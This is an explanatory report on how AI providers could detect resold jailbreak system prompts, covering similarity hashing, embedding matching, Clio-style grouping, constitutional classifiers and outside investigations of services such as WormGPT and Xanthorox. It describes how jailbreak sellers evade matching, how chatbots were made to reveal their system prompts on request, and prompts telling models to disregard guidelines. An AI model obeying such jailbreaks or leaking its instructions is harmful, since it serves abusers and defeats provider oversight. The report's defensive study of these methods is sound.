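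To avoid comparing every pair, the program divides the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five. Two prompts become candidates for a full comparison if all five numbers agree in at least one band. If s is the similarity of the prompts, b the number of bands and r the number of rows (numbers) in each, a given band agrees with probability s^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − s^r. The probability that at least one band agrees is

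P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 20 and r = 5, the formula gives these results:

| Similarity of the two prompts | One given band agrees | At least one of 20 bands agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 99.96% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 5% |

These settings work very well for a prompt with a few edits but poorly for one that somebody has substantially rewritten. The chance of detection falls quickly, as with the prompts of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and RooCode, a separate product built from its code. Patsakis and colleagues found that Cline's prompt contains 54% of the five-word sequences in RooCode's, but the two prompts' Jaccard similarity is only 0.34. The formula gives a 9% chance of catching that pair.

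The provider can catch more similar pairs by dividing the same 100 numbers into 50 bands of two, which catches the Cline and RooCode pair more than 99% of the time. But two prompts with a similarity of only 0.1 then become candidates about 40% of the time, up from 0.02%, so the provider again has a huge number of full comparisons to run.

After the bands have produced candidate pairs, the program estimates how similar each pair is. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on removing duplicates from multilingual training data, counts a pair as a match if its estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. The program then joins all documents connected by a chain of matches into one group. This would suit a jailbreak that its seller edits every week. The January and June versions may have little in common, but each version matches the next, so they end up in the same group. A chain can also join prompts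 that don't belong together if another prompt resembles both.

The threshold affects what kind of match the provider finds. *Zyda* (2024), which describes another training dataset, tested thresholds of 80% and 40%. At 80%, most matches looked very similar, while at 40%, duplicates in different formats began to appear. A provider using the lower threshold would catch heavier edits but would have to check many more matches before acting on them.

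*LSHBloom* (2024) puts the size of a MinHash index for 5 billion documents at 277 terabytes, or about 55 kilobytes per document. A provider should need much less, because it can use exact hashes to filter out repeats first and then compute one MinHash signature for each distinct prompt. If a reseller's thousand customers send the same jailbreak 20,000 times, the provider adds only one entry to the index. At 55 kilobytes each, a million distinct prompts would take up 55 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

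### SimHash

SimHash, devised by the computer scientist Moses Charikar, makes the fingerprint smaller still. The program assigns each word or phrase in the prompt a fixed, random-looking row of 64 values, each +1 or −1. It adds up the rows column by column, counting frequent words more heavily, then turns the 64 totals into a 64-bit fingerprint by recording a 1 for each positive total and a 0 for the rest. Changing a few words shifts the totals only slightly, so most of the bits stay the same. The program compares two prompts by counting the bits that differ.

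Manku, Jain and Das Sarma tested the method for Google's web crawler, which needed to recognise pages that differed only in advertisements or timestamps. Their paper, *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, reports that 64-bit fingerprints were a good choice for 8 billion pages. Those fingerprints take up 64 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the MinHash index for 5 billion documents.

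A SimHash fingerprint condenses the whole text into a small value, so it cannot show that one prompt is contained in another. Adding a long passage or replacing half of the prompt changes many of the totals, so the fingerprints look unrelated. The method therefore works best for long prompts with small changes, such as a new date or customer name that the program failed to replace.

### Comparing embeddings

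All these methods depend on shared words, but a thorough paraphrase shares few words with the original and a translation shares almost none. To compare meaning, the provider can compute an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Running a model on each distinct prompt takes more computation than hashing, but the model can be far smaller than the one answering the request.

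However, legitimate products that do the same job also have similar embeddings. Patsakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.175) between shared wording and similarity of meaning. Devin and Amp are competing coding agents whose prompts score 0.915 for similarity of meaning but only 0.014 for shared five-word sequences. The prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5 score 0.868 for similarity of meaning, with almost no text in common. A provider that treated every score above 0.85 as a match would group these competitors together. An embedding match between two unfamiliar prompts may therefore show only that both belong to coding agents, or that both set up a role-play.

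Averaging can also obscure a jailbreak within a long prompt. The researchers divided long prompts into 256-token chunks and averaged the results. With this method, a jailbreak that filled one chunk of a 25-chunk prompt would contribute only 4% of the average. The provider could compare the chunks separately, but would then have 25 times as many items to store and search.

They also compared layout by removing ordinary language and keeping only features such as headings, lists and tags. Two prompts can share a layout without sharing any sentences, so this might help detect a jailbreak that a seller has reworded but not reorganised. But comparing layout also matched the prompts of unrelated products, including an Amazon coding tool and Microsoft's assistant for Word.

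### Clio and grouping by meaning

Anthropic's paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations by meaning, which the company has used against abuse. A model writes a short summary of each conversation that answers a question such as what the user wants. The system computes an embedding of each summary and groups the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest group centre. A model then gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

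How the system groups conversations depends on what the model is asked about each one. If the model summarises the topic, a thousand customers of one jailbreak service may end up in hundreds of groups, because they ask about different things. Tamkin and colleagues mention that an analyst can instead ask about the user's prompting style. Summaries of style would be more likely to bring those customers together, though the paper does not report a test of this.

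In normal use, Clio's summaries are supposed to omit private details, the system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The minimum number of accounts would hide a jailbreak service that ran on one account, however many customers it had. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off this minimum and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic also runs these investigations on some API traffic, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

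Anthropic reports three cases of abuse that Clio uncovered:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Anthropic says it removed them for coordinated behaviour, since it does not generally close an account for a single violation of this kind.
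- Several accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Of the three cases, the role-play one is closest to a shared jailbreak. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these attempts used formats that simpler string matching would have missed. But all three cases come from Anthropic's own chat product, where people type directly to Claude, so the repeated structure was presumably in the users' messages rather than in a developer's system prompt. Anthropic does not say how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent.

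The paper's accuracy figures show that Clio's groups make sense as topics, but they are little help in estimating how often a group of accounts has one operator. Clio placed 94% of 19,476 invented conversations in the right one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects, sorted into 18 categories, partly because the model was evasive when writing and summarising them. Anthropic treated the groups as leads for human reviewers and took no automatic action based on them alone. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, which is cheap enough to repeat.

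Later work on such systems has concentrated on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio-style summaries. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that the published result would be almost the same without any one person's data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) applied differential privacy to conversations with Nano Banana, Google's image model, so that the researchers could study trends without viewing individual conversations. This approach is well suited to studying how people use AI but poorly suited to enforcement, which requires the provider to identify particular accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 post on distillation doesn't say whether its newer detection tools build on Clio.

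### Rewording, moving or burying the prompt

The studio behind the dating apps changed the names inside its code across more than 20 versions to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to link apps. A jailbreak seller could alter a prompt in a similar way to keep its copies from being linked.

When a seller rewords a prompt throughout, the provider loses its strongest evidence, a long passage of identical text. The reworded prompt's embedding may still match the original's, but the prompts of legitimate products in the same business may match it too. The model's answers can also help. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports recognising copied prompts from answers alone, even after simple paraphrasing.

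If the seller moves the prompt into the user's turn, the provider can no longer easily separate the seller's words from the customer's. An exact hash of the whole message will almost never repeat, because the customer's words vary. Messages still share word sequences, but the provider has to compare every message to find them, instead of processing each distinct system prompt once. The role-play accounts that Anthropic found through Clio suggest that providers can still detect repeated instructions in users' messages.

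Surrounding the prompt with ordinary text lowers its Jaccard similarity to other copies. Containment still works if the provider knows which passage to look for. To find an unknown passage, the provider would have to split all the text into passages and count how many accounts each one appears in. Many harmless passages would also recur, including software licences, news articles and standard code.

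A seller who keeps changing the prompt's opening also gives up the cache discount.

### Why honest accounts share prompts

Two accounts that send similar text may have different owners, because many honest developers start from text that someone else wrote. They copy an example from a tutorial, keep a software library's default instructions, or install an open-source product without ever looking at its system prompt.

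The 2026 collection of real prompts includes several from separate businesses that share wording. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, introduces itself with the same sentence as Cline and RooCode, apart from the name, and 50% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also appear in Cline's. The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome assistant and Perplexity's browser assistant overlap by 40%. Patsakis and colleagues warn that such scores describe how documents are related and do not prove that one company copied another. However, a program that looks for similar prompts could easily group these businesses as one operator.

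Popular open-source agents make the problem larger. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use their flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power outside tools such as OpenClaw, an AI agent that users run themselves. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), they could continue through the API or a pay-as-you-go plan. People who chose the API would then send much the same standard instructions from separate accounts, connected only by the software they installed. If 5,000 such accounts share one prompt and 300 accounts belong to a jailbreak service, ranking groups by size would put the honest group first.

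Very high similarity can also be misleading. Anthropic's prompts for an Opus and a Sonnet model released on the same day can have a Jaccard similarity of 0.97. The researchers had to add a rule so that their program would not treat such pairs as copies of the same document. A provider that replaces names and version numbers before matching would remove the details that distinguish these prompts.

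The provider can reduce these errors by keeping a list of widely used public templates and ignoring their text when it compares prompts. If two accounts use the same open-source agent and both add the same unusual 200-word passage, that passage is the useful evidence of a common source. A shared spelling mistake or made-up name is better evidence than a standard sentence about being a helpful assistant.

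Jailbreaks also circulate publicly. The role-play templates that Permiso recorded in 2024 were already popular in online communities, so two accounts that sent the same one could easily have belonged to unrelated people. Before treating the accounts as one service, the provider would need a connection outside the prompt, such as a shared payment card or server. It would also have to decide whether the prompt is a jailbreak, which none of these matching methods can determine.

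## Deciding whether a shared prompt is a jailbreak

Matching gives the provider a list of prompts that many conversations or accounts share. Most of them probably belong to help desks, coding assistants and other legitimate products. To find the jailbreaks, the provider can read each prompt, count how many of the conversations under it are harmful, or replay some of those conversations' requests without the prompt to see whether the model now refuses them. Providers have documented parts of the first two methods. None appears to have described the replay test, so this report presents it below as a proposal.

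### Reading the prompt

A jailbreak prompt usually has to tell the model something unusual, such as that its rules no longer apply or that it must never refuse. A person or another model can look for such instructions. The provider has to read a shared prompt only once, even if it arrived 20,000 times, so it can use a large model and have an employee check the result.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a model that works out what a text is meant to achieve, compares that with a list of categories, and reviews its own reasoning before giving a verdict. It treats an instruction to ignore guidelines or "act unrestricted" as an attempt to bypass safety rules, but accepts standard system instructions, however forcefully worded.

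That exception matters because honest system prompts are full of commands, and many of them resemble parts of a jailbreak:

| Instruction | Honest use | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in character | A game or companion app | The character's only trait is that it answers everything |
| Leave out warnings | A reference tool for doctors, who know the risks | The instruction covers every subject, including weapons and malware |
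| Never tell the customer you can't help | A help desk that passes hard cases to its staff | The prompt offers no alternative to answering |
| Keep these instructions secret | A company that doesn't want competitors to copy its work | Very little, since honest companies and jailbreak sellers both want secrecy |

However, a detector that treats system instructions as safe may miss a reseller's jailbreak, which is itself a system prompt. Much of the research assumes a different kind of attacker. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) assumes that the attacker types into a chat window and cannot see the system prompt, but in a jailbreak service the attacker wrote it. A provider would have to retest such a detector on system prompts before relying on it for them.

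Detectors can also react to alarming words instead of to what a prompt does, a problem named in the title of *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026). One of the paper's test prompts tells a model to play the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and spot prompts from malicious hackers who want a superintelligent AI to do dangerous things. A filter that counted alarming words would probably flag this test prompt, even though it asks the model to detect malicious prompts.

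The closest published work on judging whole products concerns custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and can publish in OpenAI's store. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes GPTracker, a system that collected more than 750,000 of them over eight months. Its developers used automated scoring and manual checks and found thousands that broke OpenAI's policies, including some whose creators had hidden malicious instructions in the prompts. GPTracker could find these products because they were in a public store, but a reseller does not publish its jailbreak.

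Providers have the tools to read prompts in this way. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known content, with human review of some flagged content. Anthropic says it can run several Claude models at once as classifiers, each checking for particular violations. Neither company describes a separate check of system prompts.

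### Classifiers that judge each exchange

To find out whether a prompt works and what customers do with it, the provider has to judge their requests together with the model's answers, not just read the prompt. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of classifiers that do this.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. One list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a model without safety training to write example questions and answers for each category. They added translations, paraphrases, different system prompts and known jailbreak techniques, then trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks everything sent to the model, and the other scores the answer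 token by token so that the system can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. A jailbreak reseller needs something close to a universal jailbreak, because one prompt has to work for every customer. About 183 people took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

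The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone.

Attackers learned to get around this design by making the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier to read the answer together with the question. This worked better but took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

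One system first checks every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model already computes while it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. This takes about a fortieth of the computation that the larger classifier would need on its own.

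Anthropic tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

These figures apply to weapons capable of mass casualties. A classifier trained on that subject would not flag a service that sells phishing emails or sexual role-play, so the provider needs other classifiers, which may be less accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on more than a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work. It detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, so an honest product with 10,000 sessions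 could still trigger up to 500 false alarms.

How well a classifier works also depends on what the provider asks it to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 ways of monitoring conversations with AI agents. Some attacks in its roughly 6,200 transcripts split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps, and others hid an instruction in an email or web page that the agent read. Monitors that judged what the agent did separated harmful from harmless conversations well in both cases, while those that judged the content of the conversation did little better than guessing on the hidden instructions. These results favour judging a jailbreak service by what the model did for its customers. However, the benchmark treats system instructions as messages from the user, so it can't show how well a monitor separates a reseller's contribution from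 a customer's.

### Counting outcomes across a whole service

A single flagged exchange is weak evidence that the prompt is a jailbreak, since every popular product has a few users who ask for forbidden things. The provider can learn more by adding up the results of all the exchanges that share the prompt.

Anthropic and Microsoft both say they add up results for each customer. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bases warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations "across their entire API account". Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its Azure OpenAI service, describes a system that scores each customer's pattern of use, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI content filtering* adds that authorised employees may review what the system flags.

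Neither company says that it adds up violations by prompt. Doing so would help when a reseller spreads its traffic over 300 accounts and each one stays below the warning threshold.

Even a poor classifier can be useful here. Suppose it flags 20% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. If every exchange in an honest service is harmless, the classifier flags 1% of them. If 10% of a jailbreak service's exchanges are harmful, it flags

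0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

In 1,000 exchanges, that means about 29 flags for the jailbreak service and 10 for the honest one. The standard error measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value by chance. If the exchanges are independent, the standard error of the honest service's rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.31 percentage points

The 1.9-point gap is about six times as large, so chance alone would almost never produce it. The classifier misses four out of five harmful exchanges, but the total still clearly separates the two services.

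### When a thousand exchanges count as twenty

Exchanges under one prompt are not independent. If a classifier mistakes a chemistry tutor's homework questions for something dangerous, it will make the same mistake with many students. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A strange but harmless system prompt could also raise the score of every exchange that contains it.

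Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent observations would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of exchanges and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on any two of them. With 1,000 exchanges and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number of independent exchanges is about 20. The standard error rises to about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap between the two services falls from six standard errors to about 0.85, a difference an honest service could easily produce.

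Collecting more traffic doesn't help much, because with a correlation of 0.05 the effective number of independent exchanges cannot exceed 20. A million exchanges would give the provider almost no more information than a thousand.

Even such a small correlation can badly mislead a provider. Imagine 20 honest services. The classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of exchanges in 19 of them and 10.5% in the last one, a chemistry tutor. The average is still 1%, and the correlation is about 0.05. But the tutor gets 105 flags per 1,000 exchanges, more than three times as many as the jailbreak service in the example, so a provider that ranked services by their flags would investigate the tutor first.

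The 0.05 is an illustration, and providers have not published the real value. The gap in the example would reach three standard errors only if the value were about 0.003 or lower.

The provider can reduce shared errors by comparing a chemistry tutor with other chemistry tutors instead of with all its customers, and by combining classifiers that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave the best results.

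The simplest remedy is to have someone read the flagged exchanges. In the example, about 20 of the jailbreak service's 29 flags are correct and all of the honest service's flags are mistakes, so a reviewer could probably tell the two apart in an afternoon. Review works less well when the harm is hard to recognise, or when the reviewer is another model that tends to make the same mistakes as the one that flagged the exchanges.

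A service may have many confirmed violations even if its shared prompt isn't a jailbreak, because users may be misusing a harmless prompt. The provider has to find out whether the prompt is causing the violations.

### Replaying requests without the prompt

The provider could test whether a shared prompt is a jailbreak by running a sample of the service's requests twice on its own systems, once with the shared prompt and once with a plain one. It would send neither answer to the customer. If the model refuses many more requests without the shared prompt, that prompt is suppressing refusals.

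The results might look like this for four mock services, with 200 requests from each:

| Service | Refused with its own prompt | Refused with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak reseller | 6 | 70 |
| Garden shop | 31 | 2 |
| Writing assistant | 3 | 3 |
| Security-testing company | 12 | 58 |

The garden shop's prompt makes the model refuse more often because it tells the model to turn away questions unrelated to gardening. The writing assistant's prompt doesn't change how often the model refuses. The security company's prompt and the jailbreak reseller's prompt cause similarly large drops in refusals, so a large drop is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove abuse.

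This comparison avoids much of the effect of shared errors. If the model makes mistakes on chemistry questions, it makes them with both prompts, so they largely cancel out. The provider also only has to recognise refusals, which is usually easier than recognising harm. For a service that sends 20,000 requests, replaying 200 of them twice would add 2% to the number of requests the model answers.

Anthropic has published two experiments that resemble parts of this test, though neither tested a customer's prompt. Sharma and colleagues ran the same sample of attack prompts against several versions of a system with different safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier for inputs reduced this to 2%, and adding another for outputs reduced it to 0.5%. The replay test would instead keep the safeguards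 the same and change the system prompt. The second experiment, a month-long trial of the 2026 classifiers, shows that Anthropic can run an extra check on live traffic.

In the replay test, the provider should run each request several times, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. It should use the opening messages of conversations, because later messages come with answers that the model wrote under the jailbreak, and these may keep influencing it after the prompt is removed. Removing a role-play prompt can leave a message that makes no sense, such as a question about what a character named Mira does next, so the plain prompt should keep the characters' names and drop the instructions about refusals.

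If the provider replays a request from an agent that can send emails or change files, it must simulate those tools, or the replay could send a real email. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider may have no stored requests to replay.

A jailbreak service whose customers mostly ask harmless questions would show only a small difference. The provider could then run its own fixed set of forbidden requests under the shared prompt and count how many the model answers. This would measure what the prompt can do, but not whether any customer had used it that way.

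### Blocking variants of a known jailbreak

After deciding that a prompt is a jailbreak, the provider will want to recognise edited versions of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a provider could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few examples.

Researchers collected six kinds of attack, including conversations that become more extreme step by step and requests written in code. For each kind, they gave a language model an example and had it write 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals. They used these imitations and harmless requests to build five defences, including a set of text patterns to search for. The defence that worked best was a classifier trained further on the imitations.

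After one example of each kind of attack, the trained classifier reduced the success of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions it had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code, by a factor of more than 15. The text patterns also worked well against attacks of the same kind but did much worse on the altered ones. Without any imitations, attacks got past the trained classifier about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when it had all 1,000 imitations.

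A provider that has received 20,000 copies of a resold jailbreak still has only one example of it, so starting from one example is realistic. However, the experiment is now dated, since the researchers protected GPT-4o and two small open models. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, while a reseller can keep trying new versions until one works.

The method also depends on the provider being able to recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. Peng and colleagues note that it suits cases where each failure does limited harm. It would come too late if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

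### Ordinary prompts that serve harmful businesses

Some harmful businesses don't need a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the system prompt behind the network of fake dating apps read like an ordinary role-play, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. A reviewer would find nothing in such a prompt telling the model to ignore its rules, and a classifier would see mostly flirting. Replaying the requests without the system prompt would probably make little difference, because the model is usually willing to flirt without special instructions. The provider has to look at the business as a whole, including how many personas it runs and what the people talking to them believe.

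Scientific work can be just as hard to judge. In the same report, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins and study venoms, in projects that could lead to new medicines or new poisons. Its biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

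Breaking a job into pieces has a similar effect. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance software, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks that each looked like ordinary web development. If the classifier doesn't flag any of the tasks, counting flags is little use, so the provider would have to judge several sessions together.

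### Alarming prompts with honest uses

Reviewers can mistake a legitimate prompt for a jailbreak. The prompt for a crime-writing tool may tell the model to speak as a murderer, stay in character and leave out warnings. A security company may state in its prompt that its users have permission to break into a client's systems. A reviewer would notice both prompts, and both could make the model refuse less often.

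Fiction is usually the easier case, because the provider can check the model's answers. A scene in which a character poisons her husband is harmless if it contains no usable recipe. If the model regularly includes working instructions in its stories, the provider has good reason to act, even if the prompt says it is for writing novels.

In security testing, an honest customer and a criminal may get the same answer, because both want working attack code. Only the honest customer has the client's permission, but anyone can claim to have it in a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore approve some customers in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes approval for individuals and a separate process for organisations. Some individual users must also log in with a hardware key, which presumably makes an approved account harder to steal or share. Anthropic's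 *Safeguards*, an index of help pages, lists a Cyber Verification Program and a page on exceptions to its usage policy.

Companies without approval risk interruptions, since OpenAI says it may temporarily withdraw access over suspicious cybersecurity requests. If a company supplies end-user identifiers, OpenAI may withdraw access for only one user, after human review and warnings. A customer whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked can write to support with the request ID and a short description of the task. OpenAI says clicking the thumbs-down button does not immediately remove checks on an account.

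Approval also gives the provider information only about the account holder. If an approved security company builds a product on its account and sells it to a thousand customers, the provider knows who the company is but not whether those customers have permission to attack anything.

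## Identifying the hidden prompt and model from outside

Security firms and academics can find a reseller's advertisement and buy a subscription, but the reseller's server hides the prompt and the model from them. They have still identified both for many services, and the provider can use a recovered prompt to find the accounts that send it.

### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. It covers products from 2023 and models that are now obsolete, but it remains a good introduction to the methods. The study examined 212 products that used language models for cybercrime. Only 14 were commercial services, and the other 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people build and share chatbots.

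To find the commercial services, the researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. This left 25 listings for 14 services. They obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. One seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. Three others, including the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT, took payment and sent nothing.

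The researchers found 749 chatbots through keyword searches on Poe and FlowGPT, and a text classifier marked 571 of them as suspicious. They sent these chatbots requests for malware, phishing emails and fake websites, trying each request three times, and kept the 198 that produced at least one usable answer. Because they left out chatbots whose jailbreaks didn't work, their results don't measure how common jailbreaks were on the two sites.

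The model was often easy to identify. Poe and FlowGPT showed which model each chatbot used. Of these chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 14 on Claude Instant, six on GPT-4, two on Claude 2 and two on Pygmalion-13B, an open role-play model with few restrictions. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code that named the OpenAI model it called. EscapeGPT's web traffic contained the model name "gpt-3.5-turbo" and the label "gpt-evil" for the jailbreak.

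The models behind three commercial services remained somewhat uncertain, so the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that 87% of its attributions to a model were correct and that it identified 87% of each model's answers. It matched EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT to an older OpenAI model and FreedomGPT to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2, which agreed with the other clues. But the classifier could only choose among those six models, so it would have misidentified a service that used any other.

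Of the 198 public chatbots, 143 displayed their system prompts. The researchers asked the other 55 to repeat their instructions, and 54 did. The same request worked 93% of the time on the 143 chatbots with visible prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the recovered prompts scored 0.88 for spelling and 0.83 for meaning, so a recovered prompt is likely to be close to the original but not identical.

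The study found jailbreak prompts in 197 of the 198 public chatbots, but in only three of the nine commercial services it tested. A fourth, EscapeGPT, probably had one too. Four others used models with so few restrictions that they hardly needed a jailbreak. An advertisement for a criminal chatbot was therefore weak evidence that any provider would find a jailbreak in its traffic.

Many of the products worked badly. Two-thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to requests for malicious code contained a program that compiled, compared with 5% of XXXGPT's. The researchers also tested 22 programs that were supposed to exploit two known software flaws, and none succeeded. The public chatbots refused about half of the requests for phishing websites, so their jailbreaks were unreliable. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the products' phishing emails, compared with 69% of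 phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. More expensive products did not clearly work better. WormGPT took in $28,325 in about two months, but the researchers paid for it and never received it.

### Recovered prompts and exposed keys

Asking a chatbot for its instructions still works. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering system prompts from all 41 models it tested. According to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), recovery gets worse as prompts get longer and more structured.

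A model can also invent a plausible prompt, so investigators ask for the prompt several times and compare the results. Closely matching answers suggest that the prompt is real, because an invented one would probably change between attempts. Part of the real prompt may still be missing from those answers.

An exposed API key is better evidence, because the provider that issued it can look up the account immediately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers regularly harvest keys from one-api and new-api, the programs behind many relays, by exploiting default passwords and other known weaknesses. A researcher who did the same might be breaking the law. But keys also turn up in public code, where anyone can find and report them to the provider.

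### Two products called WormGPT

The original WormGPT appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Its creator shut it down after a journalist identified him, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025, the security firm Cato Networks examined two later versions posted on BreachForums, a criminal forum. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that an account called xzin0vich posted the first in October 2024 and one called keanu posted the second in February 2025.

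Cato found that xzin0vich's version ran on Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI. Keanu's appeared to be a wrapper around Grok, xAI's model. In both cases, the seller used a system prompt to make an existing model ignore its rules.

The two products worked similarly, but only xAI was in a good position to stop the one built on its model. Keanu's service used xAI's public API, so its prompt passed through xAI's servers. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato, told The Record that xAI could in theory identify the system prompts and revoke the keys, but warned that this could become a cat-and-mouse game. Mixtral is an open model that a seller can run on its own computers. If xzin0vich did so, Mistral received no requests to search and had no key to revoke. Neither company answered The Record's questions, so it is unclear whether xAI looked for the prompt.

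### Xanthorox from outside and inside

Xanthorox is a useful test of these methods because both outside researchers and a provider have investigated it. Its seller, who charged $300 a month for the web version, said the service ran on private servers and used a model independent of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security firm Trend Micro tested this claim. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, they report that they easily obtained the chatbot's system prompt. They got the same text on several attempts, and it also appeared unrequested while they were testing something else. The prompt contained instructions to disregard guidelines and moral constraints, the personality of a flirtatious woman and descriptions of some tools. This made the seller's claim hard to believe, because someone who had built an unrestricted model would have little reason to tell it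 to ignore restrictions.

The chatbot's replies also repeatedly identified it as a Gemini Pro model. Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure and calls its downloadable models Gemma. Sancho and colleagues therefore concluded that at least part of the service ran on Google's servers, though they thought it might use other models too. The table compares their conclusions with what Google has published.

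| Question | Trend Micro's evidence from outside | Google's evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Did the seller build its own model? | Probably not, because the system prompt contained a jailbreak | No |
| Which models did it use? | Gemini Pro, possibly with others | Several commercial products, including Gemini |
| Which version of Gemini? | 1.0, based on how much text the chatbot said it could read at once | Not published |
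| Had the seller trained the model further? | Apparently, based on the chatbot's description of its training | Not published |
| What other software did it use? | Not identified | Four open-source tools: Crush, Hexstrike AI, LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI |
| Which accounts did it use? | Not visible | Google identified accounts and developer projects but did not publish how many |

Google confirmed Trend Micro's most important conclusion, telling the firm that Xanthorox had been using Google's models. The conclusions about the model version and the extra training are weaker, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own technical limits, and one whose system prompt describes an uninhibited character might repeat that description when asked about its training.

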